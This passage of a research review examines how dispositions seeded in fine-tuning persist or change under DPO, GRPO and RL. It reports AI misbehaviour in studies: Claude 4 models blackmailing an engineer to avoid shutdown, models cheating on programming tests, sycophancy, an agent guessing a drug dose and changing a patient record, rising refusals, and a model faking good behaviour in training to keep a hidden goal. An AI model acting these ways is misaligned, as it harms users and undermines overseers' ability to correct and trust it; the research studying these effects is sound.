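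DPO also used a learning rate 20 times as high as PPO and SimPO did. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between algorithms, but with a difference this large we can't say how much of DPO's greater effect comes from its objective and how much from its higher learning rate. Still, the results show that an opinion learned in SFT can change a great deal under preference optimization, at least in models of three and four billion parameters.

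### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its reference and a larger β permits stronger updates. The standard reading is the opposite. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) mentions in passing that a lower β allows more deviation.

The objective supports Plaut. If a fraction $p$ of the comparisons between answers $a$ and $b$ favour $a$, the DPO loss is lowest when

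$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last term measures how far the data moves the model, and it shrinks as β grows. Suppose the SFT model gives $a$ 10% of the time and $b$ otherwise, and 60% of the comparisons favour $a$. The share of $a$ should rise to about 87% at β = 0.1, but only to 20% at β = 0.5.

Bhatia and colleagues report that their runs with different values of β were consistent with their account. Short runs could produce this result because β also scales the first gradients in DPO, but in that case β would be affecting the speed of training rather than the strength of the anchor.

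### Why balanced preference data leaves a skew in place

When half of the comparisons favour each answer, the last term of the formula is zero, so the best policy has the same odds as the reference model, however skewed those are. The optimum for SFT on the same data is instead an even split.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) shows this difference in an experiment using American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The researchers fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on paraphrased questions, each with a different mixture of answers, from 0% to 100% Democratic in steps of ten points. They scored each model by the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority, and the scores ran from 0.00 to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on every one of the eleven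 mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every model to an even split when the new data was 40–60% Democratic, whatever the model's starting preference. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their initial preference. With DPO, the most partisan models reached an even split only when a clear majority of the new data favoured the other party. The formula predicts this too. At β = 0.1, moving a model from 99% to 50% takes comparisons that favour the other side about 61% of the time.

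GRPO did about as well as DPO except from the most extreme starting point, and for some starting models no mixture restored the balance when training included GRPO. Two results from earlier in this report probably combine to explain this. If the reward follows a balanced set of answers, both sides get the same average reward, so the skew is reward-neutral and, by the share equation, doesn't change. If the data favours the other side but the model nearly always picks the same option, most groups of samples contain no alternative to reinforce. Training with both DPO and GRPO after SFT made the original preference even harder to remove.

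Training on equal numbers of examples from each side is therefore a sensible way to correct a model's lean in SFT, but almost useless with preference pairs. But on questions that the training data covered, all five training sequences that Liu, Xu and colleagues tried exaggerated the majority opinion, and SFT alone was among the worst. The sequences that ended with GRPO exaggerated it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their opinions matched the mix of opinions in the training data much more closely.

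A corrected opinion may also be easier to reverse than one the model has held since SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues took models that leaned Democratic after training and fine-tuned them briefly on Republican answers. Among models trained in three stages, those that had leaned Democratic since SFT changed 28% of their Democratic answers, while those that had first leaned Republican changed 83%. With two stages, the figures were 26% and 37%. Prompts that argued for the other side changed few answers in either group and worked best on models that SFT had left neutral. A single score after training would not show these differences.

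### Gemini with and without its later training

Findings from research models with eight billion parameters and a few hundred survey questions may not apply to a commercial system. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 report by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, describes a comparison of Gemini models that outsiders can't make. The researchers ran SFT on the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture, and compared the results with the production models, which had also been through RL and the rest of post-training.

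The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- In short prompts that pose an alignment dilemma, an automated judge recorded how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware that it was being tested.
- Harmful requests measured unsafe answers, and harmless look-alikes measured over-refusal.
- A programming task asked the model to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it was not allowed to edit, and the judge recorded how often it cheated.
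- For everyday use, judges looked for unwanted behaviour in responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models.

The SFT-only and production models received very similar scores. This surprised the researchers, who had expected later training to matter more. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but warn against applying this to other model families or assuming it will hold for future versions of Gemini. They add that many of the behaviours the judges flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms.

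Gemini's later training may not have targeted these traits. One reader of the report suggested that Google might just be bad at safety RL. The report doesn't describe the rewards, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right. If the rewards neither favored nor penalized the traits, the result is a large-scale example of habits persisting under such rewards, but it is little evidence about whether RL could change them. OpenAI's work on safe completions and the two Qwen3Guard rewards suggest that a reward aimed at refusals can change them considerably. Untargeted rewards are a less convincing explanation for the programming result, because RL on code can easily reward cheating by accident, yet the rate of cheating apparently didn't rise much above its level after SFT.

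Similar averages may also hide differences, since two models can refuse the same share of harmless requests but not the same requests. The reader who doubted Google's safety RL added that the dilemma prompts might miss the traits that RL affects. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because it includes no model without SFT.

Another objection is that if an RL-trained model wrote the SFT answers, the "SFT-only" Gemini has learned some of RL's effects by imitation. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, by the same team, gives evidence that models can inherit traits this way. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied only the source of the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026 and often resorted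 to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both habits were much weaker with Olmo's original answers or with answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly say that an answer is wrong, hardly depended on the source of the answers. Filtering out the examples that displayed a trait often failed to remove it.

A student model can inherit a habit that isn't visible in its teacher's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues had their partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the student leaned towards its teacher's side on the opinion questions, even though teacher and student often came from different model families.

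The teacher objection matters when deciding whether SFT or RL produced the model's habits. If an earlier Gemini learned its habits through RL and SFT copied them into the next, it would be wrong to say that developers could do without safety RL. The objection matters less to whether habits last, because Gemini's later training left the SFT model's habits roughly as they were, wherever they came from.

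A test with a trait planted on purpose is still missing. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, a July 2026 post by the AI safety research group Geodesic, lists it among experiments for others to do and suggests planting a habit irrelevant to the task, such as calling software bugs goblins. Geodesic's simulations of a plain policy gradient show the crowding-out effect described earlier. When two equally rewarded habits start out equally likely and the batches are small, chance in the first few steps can decide which one crowds out the other. If large models behave this way, Gemini's unchanged averages would be an exception that needs explaining. However, the simulations have only three possible actions, and Geodesic presents them as aids to intuition.

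### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut also tested persistence, by training models for safety and then for something that might undo it. He studied agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf, and the risk that they would carry out legitimate requests carelessly. For example, when asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, one model guessed the new dose and changed the record, whereas a safe agent would have asked what the dose should be.

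The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters went through DPO on safety pairs, on helpfulness pairs, or on both in either order. Half the tasks served for training and half for testing. To measure how much of the safety gain persisted, Plaut computed

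$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then help}}-S_{\text{help only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{help only}}},$$

where each $S$ is a safety score after training. The result is 1 if helpfulness training did no damage and 0 if it left the model no safer than one that never had safety training. The average was 0.84 at both values of β that he tried. In the reverse order, almost nothing persisted. Safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, leaving 0.11 at one value of β and 0.04 at the other.

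The value gap explains only half of this. Across the agents' recorded attempts, safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated, so pairs that differed in helpfulness contained little information about safety, and training on them was unlikely to reduce it. But the low correlation should also have kept training on the safety pairs from reducing helpfulness, and it didn't.

The scoring may explain the asymmetry. An agent that spots a missing detail and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Once safety training has taught a model to do that, helpfulness training can add at most one point. Plaut similarly suggests that a safety-trained model may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. He rules out the pull toward the reference model as the main cause, because the first round of training changed the models far more despite the same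 kind of pull.

He can't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The original models already scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for helpfulness, against 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so helpfulness had less room to improve. Both stages also used DPO and trained only a small set of added parameters. The study is evidence that the effects of one stage of preference optimization can survive a later one, but it is only indirect evidence about SFT followed by RL.

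Plaut's result also contrasts with earlier chatbot research that he reviews, in which fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples removed safety training and even harmless data sometimes weakened it. His helpfulness pairs gave almost no signal about safety. Pairs that consistently preferred the reckless agent would have been a much harder test.

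## The case for shaping values early

Bhatia and colleagues' opinion experiments and the comparison of Gemini models both suggest that later training often leaves an SFT model's habits in place. Some researchers conclude that developers should settle a model's values early, before RL and perhaps as early as pretraining. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Early training data sets a model's dispositions, such as whether it admits mistakes or resists being shut down.
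2. Most of the reward in later RL is indifferent to those dispositions.
3. RL samples from the model it starts with and stays close to it.
4. Developers should therefore put dispositions right before RL begins.

Shaping values early matters only if both good and bad dispositions survive reinforcement learning (RL). Otherwise, developers could fix bad dispositions later, or early work on good ones would be wasted. Most of the experiments use documents in which an AI system behaves well or badly. Researchers call a model aligned if it acts as its developers intend, and misaligned if it acts against those intentions, for example by deceiving people or seeking power.

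### Do early documents set dispositions?

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied what the training text contained about AI. The models learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then went through midtraining, a further stage of document training before SFT. For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a temptation and either resists it or gives in. These documents made up about 1% of the text.

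The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. One question is whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
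| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. It also helped on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers. Still, both sets of questions have the same format and concern the same kinds of risk.

All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. When a prompt asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of aligned examples therefore lasted through post-training, but the model trained on misaligned examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to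 target. They did find lasting harm when they added the misaligned examples later in base-model training.

Shaping values early also doesn't require starting at the beginning of training. Aligned examples in the last 1% of base-model training led to misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. Post-training stopped at DPO, so none of these results shows what RL would have done.

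Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, make a stronger claim about timing. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a constitution, a written list of values for the model. Some models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and others trained on the same comments only during midtraining. At three billion parameters, the models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution better and chose the risky option less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Adding the comments only during midtraining hardly helped with either, but it worked at least as well as adding them from the start against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

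On the dilemmas, starting early beat midtraining by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points for the larger model trained on 500 billion. Minder and colleagues infer from this that small experiments understate the benefit of starting early. They may be right, but two model sizes are limited evidence of a trend.

These models never underwent RL. Their post-training was SFT on 300,000 single-turn conversations, and Minder and colleagues list whether the values survive RL as an open problem. Their closest test was further fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, which weakened the values in every model, though the models that began learning them early stayed ahead. The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers expressed the same persona as the pretraining comments. So even in the study that makes the strongest case for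 pretraining, the seed data determined whether the early values showed up in the assistant.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether late documents are enough, possibly because they tested different things. Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI making the kind of choice that the test asks about. Minder and colleagues' comments are about ordinary web pages, and the model has to generalize from them to a dilemma about an AI hiding fabricated trial results. Late training may be enough when the documents closely match the test, but not when the model has to generalize that far.

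A more serious objection to the premise is that SFT can overturn what a model learned from earlier documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cost led to the same choice. The model followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two conflicted. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%.

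In conversation, the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate. A developer who checked the model's values by asking about them would have missed the change.

This suggests that midtraining can't be relied on to make up for careless fine-tuning. It also supports taking care with the seed data, where a very small skew decided how the model resolved a conflict that nearly all the other examples left open.

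### Is later reward indifferent?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's own rewards had encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training used ordinary chat without tools. In scenarios where the model had to act by itself, it drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

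One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Another is that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that when the company ran a scaled-down version of its alignment post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

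A reward meant to target a disposition can fail to favor or discourage it in practice if the RL prompts never include the situations where the disposition causes trouble. This can be addressed during RL, however. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied instructions to the existing RL prompts, the model improved faster on the test scenarios, even though it never needed the tools.

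A controlled comparison at OpenAI also supports the premise. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. A model rewarded for those traits did significantly better than one trained on the ordinary mixture on 7 of 10 tests of alignment and health advice, but a model rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction following on the same conversations did significantly better on none. A general reward evidently doesn't reinforce these traits much more than the ordinary mixture does.

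Developers can choose to have RL reward the traits they seeded in SFT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection seeded its Beam model's identity as a helpful assistant in SFT and then rewarded that identity in RL. The RL prompts included attempts to talk the model out of it.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken a disposition that its reward doesn't measure. In a simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small networks first learned from people to respect certain constraints and then trained on task completion alone. Without replay of the earlier data, their probability of breaking a constraint rose from below 1% to above 99%. With full replay, it averaged about 12%. The networks are far simpler than a language model, but the reason for the result is general. If breaking a constraint helps to finish a task, a reward for finishing favours breaking it.

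### What survives RL

The case for preparing a model before RL is fairly strong for skills. Qu reviews earlier work in which midtraining on particular reasoning behaviours let a model that had stalled under RL keep improving. The case is harder to make for values, because RL could still change a few habits a lot even with the low average drift measured in *RL's Razor*.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether early differences in alignment persist through RL, using four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three had also trained on constitution documents, and two of those had more carefully written SFT data. After the same RL, the versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned. But the RL prompts and rewards targeted harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether a good start lasts when the reward is about something else.

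OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes much closer to the situation the argument describes. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini and midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. They midtrained a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents and gave a third no midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RL with verifiable rewards for mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training at any point.

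The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions without matching documents. The pattern did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On agent tests for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

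OpenAI concludes that the documents have less effect on topics further from their subject matter, and that additional RL matters more. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, although nothing in the reward concerned safety. This is some evidence against the idea that such a reward leaves dispositions unchanged. All the tests let the model reason before answering, so perhaps it applied the rules better because it reasoned better.

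One of the original researchers was more hopeful about the results. He pointed out that the differences on the questions lasted through heavy RL, that both kinds of document raised chat scores above the copy without documents, and that some of the agent tests closest to the documents also improved. His team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and he expected better documents to do more.

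Both readings are compatible with the data because they rely on different comparisons. Early data made a lasting difference in chat compared with no documents. But testing whether a skew survives requires comparing the aligned documents with the misaligned ones, and in that comparison the direction of the skew made little consistent difference outside the original questions. Both sides suspect that the documents mainly made alignment a more prominent subject for the model, whichever way the stories ended. If the two kinds of document never led to different behaviour in chat, RL had no difference to erase, and the result is evidence about how documents generalize rather than about RL.

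Baines and colleagues avoided part of this problem, because their charter documents did change the model's choices under SFT. They transferred the midtraining to Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and trained it on the ambiguous assignments with either SFT or GRPO, without letting it reason first. After SFT, the charter-trained model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model. After GRPO, the gap was only 8 points, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

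This can be consistent with the share equation even though every rewarded choice satisfied both motives, because the model may apply one motive more accurately than the other. The charter requires several comparisons in a fixed order, and finding a low price is probably easier for a model that has to answer at once. Suppose the model starts out using the charter for 60% of its choices, and picks the right crew 70% of the time when it uses the charter and 80% of the time when it chooses by price. If that gap stays constant, the share of charter-based choices falls to 36% after 10 units of training. The figures are invented, but they show how RL can replace a value with a shortcut when both lead to the same answer.

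When the model could reason first, RL only slightly weakened a moderate preference for the charter. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

### Can RL put values right later?

Jagadeesh and colleagues' main result is the best evidence that it can. Their model, trained with the trait reward on 5% of the data, scored higher than one trained with the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests that weren't used in training. The average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points, with 30 significant improvements and 3 significant declines.

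In a narrower version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rewarding good conduct in one area can therefore change conduct in others, which weakens the claim that developers must instil broad values before RL. In their summary of the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the starting model had no special training on documents about good behaviour.

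Part of the improvement came with more caution, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, since the trait-trained model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests counting only questions that neither model refused.

The study supports late correction when the reward targets the trait and the model already shows it fairly often. The comparison model, trained without the trait reward, still scored 0.41 on the trait test, while the model trained with it scored 0.61. Nobody had deliberately given the starting model a bad disposition. If SFT had left it admitting its mistakes in only one answer out of ten thousand, RL would hardly ever have sampled an admission to reward. The experiment also had only one starting point, so we can't tell whether good and bad seed data would have produced the same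 result after RL.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence by fine-tuning two models on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model and one that had not been through RL. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model lost 0.08 points and the other lost 0.36. They acknowledge that RL of any kind might have produced this resistance. If so, RL could also entrench a bad disposition left over from the seed data, which would strengthen the case for correcting it before RL.

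Tice and colleagues give another reason to shape values before RL, though they haven't tested it. A model that has acquired an unwanted goal and recognizes that it is in training might behave well to avoid being changed. It would then earn the same reward as a model that behaves well sincerely, so RL could not favour one goal over the other. Better starting values might keep such a goal from forming. Better rewards alone wouldn't solve the problem, because it could arise even when developers reward good behaviour.

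*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an online essay, argues instead that instruction-tuned models already have reasonably good values and that the highest risks come from compute-heavy RL. On that view, the urgent task is to stop RL from spoiling those values. Kutasov and colleagues similarly warn that their documents don't replace good RL, and they wouldn't expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

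Even where early documents work, a simpler method may work as well. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with that word in the prompt, and tested it without the word. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. Fine-tuning with a prompt that openly asked for harmful advice reduced the rate further, without any midtraining. The documents also did not reliably help models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

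An experiment on late correction would need at least two starting models, one with ordinary SFT and one fine-tuned to hide its mistakes in, say, 95% of cases. Both would go through the same RL with a reward for honesty until they scored equally well, and then through a long stretch of RL on mathematics and code. This last stage would test whether a corrected disposition is less stable than an original one, as Liu, Xu and colleagues found with their partisan models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports gains from alignment training late in the process, but the company did not test whether those gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

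## When the reward favours the skew

Most of the rewards discussed so far were either unrelated to the seed's habits or designed to target them. A reward can also favour an unwanted habit by accident. Sometimes the people or models judging the answers give higher scores because of the habit. In other cases the habit itself has no effect on the score, or even lowers it, but it tends to occur in answers that are better for other reasons. RL then makes the habit more common along with whatever made those answers good.

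### How a useless phrase earns reward

Suppose the library's most careful librarian wrote some of the seed answers and ended each of them with "Happy reading!" After SFT, the model gives six answers to a question about renewing a loan. A judge scores each answer out of ten for accuracy and completeness, ignoring the sign-off. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Ends with "Happy reading!" |
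|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes |
| B | 8 | No |
| C | 7 | Yes |
| D | 5 | No |
| E | 4 | No |
| F | 3 | No |

A third of the six answers have the sign-off. If the library draws two at random and keeps the better one, it keeps an answer with the sign-off 53% of the time. This rises to 65% if it keeps the best of three, and to 100% if it keeps the best of all six. Selecting for quality therefore also selects for the sign-off, even though deleting the sign-off from answer A wouldn't lower that answer's score.

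The same thing happens in RL. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a habit's share at the optimum of the KL-regularized objective:

$$I^*-I_0=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{R/\beta}\big).$$

Here $g$ is 1 for answers with the habit and 0 for the rest, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ under the reference model. The share rises when the habit is more common among highly rewarded answers. If β is large, the change is roughly $I_0(1-I_0)(\bar R_1-\bar R_0)/\beta$, where $\bar R_1$ and $\bar R_0$ are the average rewards with and without the habit. This is the share equation's rule with average rewards in place of success rates. If we rescale the library's scores to run from 0 to 1, the phrase rises from 33% of answers to 46% at β = 0.5 and to 74% at β = 0.1.

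When β is small, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the averages. If A and B swapped scores, answers with the phrase would still score higher on average, but training would remove the phrase if the penalty were weak enough, because the highest-scoring answer would lack it.

Eight pairs in the table compare an answer containing the phrase "Happy reading!" with one that lacks it, and the answer with the phrase wins seven times. The labels record which answer won but not why, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward the phrase itself. The policy could then get a higher reward by adding the phrase to a bad answer.

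Shapira and colleagues looked for reward gaps of this kind in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. But raters may prefer agreement itself, so this test doesn't isolate habits that gain reward only because they appear alongside other rewarded traits.

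### A keyword that reached every answer

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model whose answers tended to be better when they contained the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the rankings for preference training. The word appeared in 19.4% of answers before training and in 100% after either PPO or DPO. Without preference training, using a reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%.

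Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similarly matched pairs.

Using a reward model with no bias toward "AI" didn't solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones that scored the answer without the word higher in matched pairs. Picking the best of several answers still raised the word's share with all four because, as in the library example, the model's better answers were the ones that contained it. Picking the best of 16 raised the share from 11.0% to 33.2% even when answers with the word were only slightly better, but the share didn't rise when they were no better.

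The researchers created the link deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. A weak link seems easy to acquire by accident, for example from a teacher model that writes better answers than the other sources but also overuses certain phrases. The weak-link result is therefore more relevant to ordinary models than the rise to 100%.

This complicates the matched-seed experiment. Two seed datasets might both contain "Happy reading!" in a third of their answers, with the phrase attached to the best answers in one and the worst in the other. The same reward would then make the phrase more common in the first model and less common in the second, and a researcher who varied only the phrase's share would miss this.

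### OpenAI's creature words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an unwanted habit spread through several generations of a commercial model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in odd metaphors. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming.

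The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. Nerdy's hidden instructions were to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT's output.

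The instructions could explain some of that. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared RL rollouts that contained creature words with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This association doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or the playful writing around them, because OpenAI doesn't describe comparing answers that differed only in those words.

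The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that creature words became more common during training both with and without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. The company inferred that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Something else in the training could have caused both increases. A run without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

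OpenAI then suggests a feedback loop in which rewarded rollouts contain the tic, developers reuse rollouts as SFT data, and the next model produces the tic more readily. The company searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It inferred the rest of the loop. It doesn't say how many of those examples came from rewarded rollouts, or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them.

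OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. It also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered training data that contained them, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality, so the habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It is harder to say whether GPT-5.5 got the habit from SFT data, from a reward still in use when its training began, or from both. OpenAI resorted to an instruction that suppressed the words in Codex, its coding tool.

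### Spread from one prompt to others

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the transfer that OpenAI inferred. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers containing the word "goblin", always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The models then used the word in 56% and 60% of answers under that prompt, and in 39% and 51% under other prompts.

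A prompt that cast the model as a playful mentor, which is closer to Nerdy, gave a very different result. After training under it, the word was 62 percentage points more common with that prompt than with others. Across four behaviours, habits generally spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt resembled its state with no system prompt. Goblin mentions trained under a quirky personality should therefore have stayed mostly within it, which counts somewhat against OpenAI's explanation.

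The model's history may explain this. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, further goblin training under a particular prompt strengthened the habit about equally everywhere. ChatGPT had been mentioning goblins more often since GPT-5.1, so the habit may already have been part of the model's default behaviour when the Nerdy reward strengthened it.

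Those results come from SFT, but a behaviour learned by RL can spread in the same way. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on programming problems during GRPO under a prompt that described it as a programmer. It cheated in 50% of its answers under that prompt and in 54% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

### One model's rollouts as another's seed

The reuse of rollouts that OpenAI describes is ordinary practice. DeepSeek did it for R1's second SFT stage. *MintAct* (2026) trained a separate RL specialist for each kind of digital task, then fine-tuned one model on the specialists' successful attempts. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) used correct answers from an RL-trained model in training a fresh model, which then began the next stage of RL.

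SFT on the answers a model gave during RL can recover nearly everything that RL taught it. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the answers, or rollouts, from 1,000 steps of RL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then ran plain SFT on the original model, using only the last step's answers, both right and wrong, with no scores. On logic puzzles, the original model was 72 percentage points behind the RL model, and SFT reduced the gap to less than one point. On two mathematics tests, the smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base learned about as much from the rollouts as from new answers by the finished RL model.

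The order of the data mattered because the model's behaviour followed whichever answers it was currently copying. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the whole archive backwards, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% during the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the model reached older answers.

They measured accuracy, not verbal tics, but SFT copies both. Developers usually keep only the best rollouts, which can make a tic even more common. In the library example, the phrase appears in 33% of the answers but in 65% of a seed built by keeping the best of every three.

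When developers use one model's RL rollouts as seed data for another, a skew can start in either SFT or RL. A librarian's sign-off can enter through SFT and then become more common under a reward for accuracy. A reward for playfulness can turn an occasional metaphor into a tic, which the next model then learns to imitate from its seed data. A matched-seed experiment can show that a model got a habit from its seed data, but finding out how the habit got there requires tracing the examples back to the model that wrote them and the reward it was trained with.

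### What breaks the loop

Copying alone usually doesn't make a trait grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism and sycophancy, then trained each new generation on the previous one's outputs. When they used SFT and started from the same initial model each time, the traits mostly persisted or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 trials showed clear growth. Traits grew reliably when the researchers used DPO to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's and carried the weights over between rounds. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original weights.

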